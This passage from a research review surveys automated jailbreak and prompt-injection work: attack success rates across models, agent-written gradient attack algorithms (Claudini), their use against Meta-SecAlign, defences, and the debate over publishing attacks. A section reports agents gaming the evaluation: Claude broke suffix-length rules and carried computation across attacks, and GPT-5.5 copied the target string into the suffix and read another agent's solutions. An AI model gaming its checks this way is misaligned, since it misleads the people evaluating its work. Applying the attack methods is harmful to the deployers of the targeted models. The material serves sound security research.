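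The attacks had their lowest average success rate, 9.1%, on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. Half of them never worked on it, but Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and RTS 51%. The other 28 averaged about 5%. Mousetrap disguises a request and gives the model steps for recovering it. RTS puts the request in a crime report and asks for an analysis.

The two OpenAI models also had different weaknesses. The 94% version of JAIL-CON never worked on GPT-OSS-120B. Attacks that present a request as code, a database query or another formal structure averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that a commercial assistant has to handle structured requests well, which gives attackers more to exploit. They did not test this explanation, and the averages cover only three of the 30 attacks.

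Small groups also make it hard to say which kind of search suits which model. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts after seeing the model's replies averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many independent versions. On GPT-5.1, the attacks that try many versions did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8%. But there are only five of them, and their lead comes from the two variants of one unusually effective method, JAIL-CON. The other three averaged about 24%, slightly less than the attacks that revise their prompts.

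More recent models differ just as much. Wu and colleagues tried 30 Skills on three of them, and the average success rate was 90.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 31.3% on GPT-5.5 and 11.4% on Claude Opus 4.8. The type of attack mattered much less, with averages between 44% and 48% for each of the three largest categories. For both sets of attacks, the best way to find a model's gaps is probably to try a wide variety of methods, including some that failed on other models.

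### Principles that the software does not test

A working copy of an attack doesn't show why it works. Jailbreak Foundry's auditor checks that the program follows the specification, not that each step is necessary. Paper2Skill records a mechanism, but takes it from the paper. If the paper's explanation is wrong, the Skill will contain the same mistake, and its attack may still succeed.

The copy of GTA built from the paper alone succeeded on about 51% of requests, while the one built with the code succeeded on 100%. Fang and colleagues concluded that code mostly supplies practical details, such as default settings and output formats, rather than new mechanisms. If so, those details account for about half of GTA's success, so the idea described in the paper can't fully explain the published rate. Working copies make it easier to test this by ablation.

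AutoRedTeamer is the only one of the three systems intended to derive new attacks from principles, so its results could be evidence of principle transfer. Zhou and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 70B with three attack libraries. The four human-made attacks it started with had a success rate of 75%, the agent's own additions had 78%, and the two together had 82%. On 240 requests, the combined library succeeded about 17 more times than the human-made attacks alone. Zhou and colleagues report one result for each library, and chance could easily explain the smaller differences.

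Many of the agent's additions are published methods, such as rewriting a request in the past tense, or familiar devices, such as role play and appeals to authority. Zhou and colleagues describe only two as novel, one based on obscure cultural references and one on puzzles. The cultural-reference method by itself succeeded on 48% of requests, compared with 40% for ArtPrompt, a published attack that draws sensitive words as pictures made of characters, and 63% for a jailbreak prompt written by a human expert.

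The most successful combination the system found joined that expert's prompt with ArtPrompt. It reached a success rate of 83%, slightly higher than the whole system's, without any of the agent's additions. Choosing the right attacks had a much larger effect than adding new ones. On GPT-4o, success fell from 69% to 43% when the system had no record of past results, and to 12% when it chose attacks at random.

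To find out whether the principles helped, Zhou and colleagues would have needed to compare these attacks with ones the same model invented without reading any papers, since models can think of jailbreaks unaided, as Claude did in 2023 when it suggested Base64. Zhou and colleagues could also have tested the principles directly. For example, the proposal for cultural references assumes that safety filters lack the knowledge to recognise harm in an obscure allusion. If so, obscure references should work better than famous ones in otherwise similar prompts. AutoRedTeamer judges a new attack mainly by its success rate and makes no such comparison.

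### The dispute over publishing attacks

Software that helps developers test their models can also help people misuse them. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for responsible release, as do Wu and colleagues. Fang and colleagues have nevertheless made their code public. Zhou and colleagues say they reported the weaknesses they found to the affected companies before publishing.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) publishes results but not the attacks. It reports tests of 12 known jailbreak techniques on eight open models, done for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Only authorised auditors and trusted researchers can get the prompts, templates, code and exact procedures. The team restricts access to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from tuning models to the test.

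Jailbreak Foundry's results suggest that withholding code alone offers limited protection. Eight of its 30 attacks had no usable public code, so the system rebuilt them from the papers. The rebuilt versions had an average success rate of 85.6%, compared with 90.0% in the papers. Withholding the procedure as well would be more effective, but the MLCommons attacks come from published research and other known sources, so a determined attacker may find them anyway. Keeping the test useful is probably the stronger reason for secrecy here.

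Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Maple and colleagues found that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack, but fell for three of the eight models. They suggest several possible reasons for the decreases, including real robustness, errors by the judge and a failure to understand the altered prompts. The attacks could also have been copied inaccurately, but most researchers have no way to check this.

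The case for publishing an attack is that nobody can design an effective defence without knowing how it works. *XOXO* (2025) makes this argument about the attack it describes on AI coding assistants. The researchers told GitHub about the problem before publishing and believe that GitHub has since fixed it. Their argument supports explaining how an attack works, but not necessarily releasing a program that anyone can run.

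In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 80 papers on the security of language technology and found that few followed the norms of computer security. One norm is to tell a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it, so that the maker has time to fix it. Lent and colleagues also encourage researchers to share code where appropriate, because defenders are often busier and slower than attackers. They cite a report on a group of widely exploited flaws, more than half of which attackers exploited within a day of disclosure. That figure supports sharing information with defenders quickly, but also warning the maker first.

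Warning developers in advance works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software bugs. A company may block a particular prompt without removing the weakness behind it. If a model's weights are public, its developer also can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando (2025) raises a different objection, that many jailbreak papers teach researchers very little. He compares the field to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed to classify photographs most accurately. He argues that too many papers find a slightly better way to exploit a known weakness. He contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a classic type of software flaw. After an early paper explained how to exploit them, the important later work found fundamentally new kinds of exploit or developed defences.

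Rando thinks a jailbreak paper should break a system people believe is robust, reveal a new type of weakness, or examine a new kind of model or use. He advises against looking for another fictional scenario or encoding, or making a small change to get past a patch. Some of his colleagues replied that incremental work builds a community whose knowledge may lead to breakthroughs. Rando largely agrees, but thinks those researchers would usually achieve more by working on other problems.

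Automated testing partly supports his argument. If software can produce variations on role play or rewording in minutes, researchers have less reason to write a paper about each one. But the ten-model comparison shows that a variation can be a useful test even if it teaches researchers little. Mousetrap is a familiar kind of attack that disguises a request and has the model decode it, but it exposed the largest gap that Fang and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-120B.

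## AI agents that rewrite attack algorithms

Systems such as Jailbreak Foundry rebuild attacks that have already been described. Other researchers have given AI agents the code of existing defences and attacks and let them write, run and revise their own attack programs. The results from these agents are the most direct challenge to the 2020 conclusion by Tramèr and colleagues that people must design adaptive attacks by hand.

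### Agents against published image defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 75 defences against adversarial images. For each defence, an agent gets the code, a working way to run it, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each pixel. The agent breaks the defence if its altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half of what it was on the originals. Accuracy can be measured directly, so the benchmark doesn't need a judge.

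Real research code accounts for 51 of the 75 defences. The researchers searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with code, but they could run the code from only 46. Some of those 46 papers had more than one implementation. The other 24 defences come from a Google self-study course, whose writers reimplemented published defences to make them as easy to analyse as possible.

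The agent works in four steps. It gets the defended model running in a standard form, makes it possible to calculate a gradient, tries the fast gradient sign method, and then extends that to projected gradient descent (PGD). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step on 31 of the 51 research defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11.

When the agent couldn't calculate a gradient, the defence nearly always contained a step that had none, which is the problem BPDA solves. In one case, the agent made up a gradient by adding up the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a gradient existed but was misleading, the agent never found a remedy. Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers, but giving the agent the relevant paper did not help much. The agent seems to have had trouble applying a known idea to unfamiliar code.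 No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version.

Carlini and colleagues added newer models in the version they published in July 2025.

| Model running the agent | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
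| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. A developer who tested only on the tidy course code would have missed most of the improvement. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the 37% figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

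### A loop for improving attack algorithms

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, asked agents to improve the attack algorithm itself. They released the work in March 2026 and revised it in November. Their agents started with a library of 33 published methods, including GCG and many of its descendants, and repeated the same loop:

1. Read the library, the results so far and a log of earlier attempts.
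2. Write a new version of an attack algorithm.
3. Run it on a few practice targets with a fixed computing budget.
4. Save the code, record the result and note what to try next.

The budget counts arithmetic operations, so an algorithm can't win just by running longer. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens, the researchers count $2NT$ operations for running the model and another $4NT$ for calculating the gradient. A gradient step therefore takes as many operations as testing three candidate suffixes, and the agent has to decide how to divide the budget between calculating gradients and testing candidates.

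The practice task is to find a suffix that makes a model write a random string of tokens. Many published attacks include parts that help only with jailbreaks, such as a penalty for refusals or extra weight on an agreeable first word. These parts don't help with a random string, because safety training doesn't teach a model to avoid it and the model has no tendency to write it, so the score depends on how well the algorithm searches. Panfilov and colleagues also removed the jailbreak-specific parts from most of the older methods that had them, so a method that ranks low in their comparison may still work well for jailbreaks.

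The score is GCG's loss divided by the number of tokens in the target. If the score is $\mathcal{L}$, the typical probability of each target token is $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$. A score of 2.12 means about 12% per token, and a score of 0.12 means about 89%. For a ten-token target, the chance of getting the whole string is less than one in a billion at a score of 2.12 and about 30% at 0.12.

The table gives results on Qwen 2.5 7B. To separate the effect of the agents' ideas from that of simple tuning, the researchers also ran Optuna, which automatically searches for good settings, for 100 trials on each of 25 older methods.

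| Algorithm | Loss on practice targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best older method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Best older method, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Written by GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Written by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Written by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Tuning alone more than halved the older method's loss on practice targets. Comparing a new attack with old ones at their default settings therefore tends to exaggerate the improvement. Panfilov and colleagues urge anyone proposing a new attack to compare it with older attacks tuned by an agent, or to tune the new one in the same way. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, plus five data-centre graphics processors. The GPT-5.5 run took about 19 minutes per experiment.

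### Results on other models and another task

Panfilov and colleagues name Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B as small models used in development. They then ran the algorithms on new random targets with these models and two others. The table compares Claude's best algorithm, version 82, with the best older method for each model.

| Model | Best older method, default settings | Best older method, tuned | Claude's version 82 |
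|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B (not used in development) | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B (not used in development) | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

This comparison puts version 82 at a disadvantage because the older method it is compared with differs by model and was chosen after the results were known. The best single older method, after tuning, had an average loss of 2.51, compared with 1.85 for version 82. Version 82 was far ahead on Qwen, the model Claude had used to develop it, and on Llama 3, but on Llama 2 it did no better than ordinary GCG, which had a loss of 4.15.

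The researchers then tried a real attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. They took 50 harmless user requests and injected an instruction and a 20-token suffix into the untrusted part of each prompt. The attack succeeded if the model wrote one fixed, harmless word instead of doing what the user had asked. The best algorithms from Claude and Kimi succeeded on 100% of the requests, GPT-5.5's on 92%, and the best tuned older method on 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Claude's 84%.

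This is an impressive case of method transfer, because the agents had never worked on prompt injection or on this model, and nine extra successes in 50 are unlikely to be due to chance. But Meta-SecAlign is based on Llama 3, and version 82 also did well on random targets with Llama 3 8B, so the result is weaker evidence about models from other families. Making a model write one word is also easier than making an agent carry out a harmful action, and Nasr and colleagues had already reached 96% against Meta-SecAlign in a different test.

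In a separate experiment on an open safeguard model from OpenAI, the best agent-written algorithm succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

### Where the winning algorithm came from

To find out how much the old attacks contributed, Panfilov and colleagues also ran the loop with GCG as the only starting method. The best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. The GCG-only run beat every older method at default settings, but not the best one after tuning. Earlier research may have contributed more than the difference in loss suggests, since the agent's training data probably described many of these attacks.

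Claude wrote 124 versions in the run that produced version 82. The table shows the main steps. Each loss is the best Claude reached with that design, including later versions that changed only the settings.

| Version | Main idea | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GCG with several later refinements | 5.24 |
| 6 | ADC combined with LSGM | 0.54 |
| 19 | ADC with the losses added instead of averaged | 9.11 |
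| 26 | Versions 6 and 19 merged, then tuned to give version 82 | 0.12 |
| 86 | Random changes when the search stalls | 0.37 |
| 90 | A return to the best point found before each random change | 0.90 |

ADC and LSGM were both published in 2024. GCG swaps one token for another, but ADC gives each position in the suffix a weighted blend of all possible tokens. It adjusts these weights smoothly, much as an image attack adjusts pixels, and gradually narrows each blend to a single token. LSGM shrinks the part of the gradient that passes through the model's normalisation layers, so the more direct routes between layers have more influence on the search.

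Version 19 did very badly, but its one idea is part of the winning algorithm. ADC runs several searches at once and averages their losses. Claude added the losses instead, so that the number of searches would no longer affect each search's step size. With $K$ searches, adding makes the gradient $K$ times larger, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate (the setting that controls step size) by $K$. The closely related version 63 runs six searches with a learning rate of 10, equivalent to a rate of 60 with averaging. Version 26 therefore works much like version 6 with different settings.

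In a separate run, Kimi also ended up combining ADC with LSGM, using eight searches and a learning rate of 220, with averaging. The fact that two agents found the same combination suggests that it stands out among the options in the library. The exact settings seem to matter less, since the agents chose very different ones and still had similar losses on new targets.

Changes to the settings account for at least 87 of the 124 versions. How much this tuning added is unclear, because nobody ran Optuna on the combination of ADC and LSGM. Tuning ADC alone with Optuna lowered its loss on new Qwen targets from 8.62 to 5.24, so tuning without the combination was not enough. Running Optuna on version 6 for the same number of trials would show whether an agent was needed after the two methods were combined.

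Panfilov and colleagues report no fundamentally new algorithms. They found most of the new ideas in the techniques for escaping a stalled search, as in versions 86 and 90, but neither beat version 82. They regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because their loop makes an agent run a complete attack to test any idea. A human researcher can test part of an idea, see why it failed and change course. This explanation is reasonable, but they would have to try a different loop to confirm it.

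### How the agents gamed the score

In another run, which produced 189 versions, Claude reduced the loss to 1.19 by legitimate means and then ran out of improvements. After about 95 versions, it began to exploit the evaluation. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed. It tried many random starting points and kept the lucky ones, which brought the loss down to 0.60. Finally, it started each attack from the best suffix of the previous attack, so computation accumulated across attacks while each one stayed within its budget. This reduced the loss to 0.03.

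None of this produced a better algorithm. A lucky starting point or an inherited suffix helps on the practice targets but little on others, and these versions did poorly when the researchers tried them on held-out targets.

GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the random string it had to elicit, so GPT-5.5 copied the string into the suffix as a starting point. Language models readily repeat text they have just read. The shortcut works on any random string, so held-out targets did not expose it. This version had a loss of 0.09 on practice targets and 0.04 on new ones, the lowest of any algorithm in the comparison.

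The prompt injection test did reveal the problem, because the shortcut version did worse there than the best tuned older method. Testing on new examples of the same task can show that an algorithm has fitted particular targets, but it takes a different task to show that the algorithm exploits the task's design. Panfilov and colleagues had also noticed the trick in the code, and they told GPT-5.5 not to use it and left that version out of their main comparison.

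The researchers had to stop one more run after GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, then read Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. They restarted the run from an earlier point.

### Agents as a minimum test for defences

Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defence should have to withstand attacks developed by agents like these, and that claims that it is robust are not credible if it can't. They base this on the history of adaptive attacks, which shows that designers have often tested their defences too weakly. An agent can supply a stronger attack for the price of a subscription and some computing time.

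The Meta-SecAlign result supports only part of this. The agents had developed those algorithms without seeing the defence, so the test shows that existing attacks were badly tuned, not that an agent can work out a defence's particular weakness. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang et al., 2026), which shares several authors with *Claudini*, came closer to a full adaptive test.

Shilov and colleagues' defence tells the model which parts of a prompt to trust, and learns how much each attention head should reduce its attention to the untrusted parts. Ben-Tov and colleagues had also stopped attack suffixes by weakening attention, but tested this only against suffixes made without the mitigation. Shilov and colleagues started with the best attack from *Claudini* and had GPT-5.6 Sol revise it 50 times to beat their defence on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. They then measured how much computation the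 attack needed to succeed on half of 100 test cases from each of two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No defence or SecAlign training | With the new defence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 to 2.7 times |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ operations | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2 to 3.6 times |

The defence did not stop the attack, but it made the attack about three times as expensive, which is more useful to know than a pass or a fail. The comparison put the defence at a disadvantage, because the agent had tailored the attack to it and not to the alternatives. The threefold figure could still fall, since the agent practised on only six examples and its chosen attack worked on three of them. Another agent or a longer run might well find a better attack.

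Failing such a test is much more informative than passing it, since a defence may pass only because its code is hard to run. In the March 2025 results for *AutoAdvExBench*, every agent failed to break the defences written for old versions of TensorFlow, for reasons unrelated to security.

A tailored attack can also fail because it gets too little feedback. Shilov and colleagues trained black-box attackers by rewarding them for successful injections. The attacker trained against the new defence beat it only 3% of the time, while one trained against SecAlign beat it 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that the tailored attacker succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. Testing with only the tailored attack would have overstated the defence's strength.

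### The limits of white-box access

The algorithms in *Claudini* need gradients, so outsiders can't run them on commercial models whose weights are secret. Panfilov and colleagues give this restriction as one reason to expect little serious misuse. They also argue that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them. A company can still run the algorithms on its own models, and anyone can run them on open-weight models.

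White-box access also makes some attacks look more practical than they are. In the Meta-SecAlign test, the researchers gave the model token IDs directly. An ordinary attacker has to supply text, and the tokenizer sometimes converts a suffix's text into different tokens from the original ones. The 100% success rate may therefore be too high for someone who can only plant text on a web page. Requiring each suffix to convert back to the same tokens would show how much difference this makes.

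How well a defence works depends on the attacker's access. The best black-box attack that Shilov and colleagues tried on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 97% of the time with no defence and 10% of the time with their defence. A white-box attacker with enough computing power still succeeded against it at least half the time. For a company that keeps its weights secret, the black-box figure is closer to the risk from outsiders, although a better black-box attack could raise it.

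### A working algorithm without an explanation

*Claudini* provides strong evidence that methods transfer, but it does not identify a principle that explains why they work. The agents recorded an idea for each version, then checked only whether the loss fell. Nobody has explained why ADC and LSGM work so well together on Qwen.

LSGM does not help in every case. Adding it to I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, lowered the average loss across five models only from 3.43 to 3.23, and after tuning, I-GCG did better without it (2.51 compared with 2.97). On Gemma 2 2B, plain ADC had a lower loss (0.27) than version 82 (1.41). A good explanation of why the combination works would let testers predict which models and methods it suits, instead of having to run the algorithm on each new model to find out.

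Agents can look for causes if researchers require it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, built a loop that attacks coding agents using only what an outside tester can observe. Before it writes an attack, the system must state why the attack should work, what conditions it needs and what observation would prove the explanation wrong. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and only if

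$$\frac{\text{confirmations}+1}{\text{conclusive tests}+2}\ge 0.6.$$

Three confirmations in four tests give 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 0.57, which is not.

The researchers then allowed one attack on each new test case. Attacks based on the saved explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method, which saved attacks or strategies instead. Part of that gap came from the stronger models that Mao and colleagues used in their system. With the same model as its competitors, the system tied for first on one benchmark and led by one point on another and about 11 points on the third.

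Removing parts of the loop gives better evidence that the explanations helped. When the researchers dropped the requirement to say what would disprove an explanation, average success on new cases fell by 13 points. In one setting, removing a separate agent that reviews the explanations every ten rounds barely changed success during the search, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new cases by 18 points. Researchers using a loop that measures only whether attacks work during the search, as the one in *Claudini* does, could miss such a loss unless they also run held-out tests.

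A model reads a record of each attack and decides whether it confirms the explanation, so a plausible but wrong explanation may pass. Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to design repairs, which tests the causes more directly. Each repair removes the condition that one family of attacks is supposed to depend on, for example by checking authorisation before a risky action. Together, the repairs cut attack success by 41 percentage points, to about 35%. With the best general-purpose filter, attack success was about 14 points higher than with the repairs. But a check on risky actions might block many attacks regardless of why they work. Testing each repair on the attack families it was not designed for would show whether the explanations had identified separate causes.
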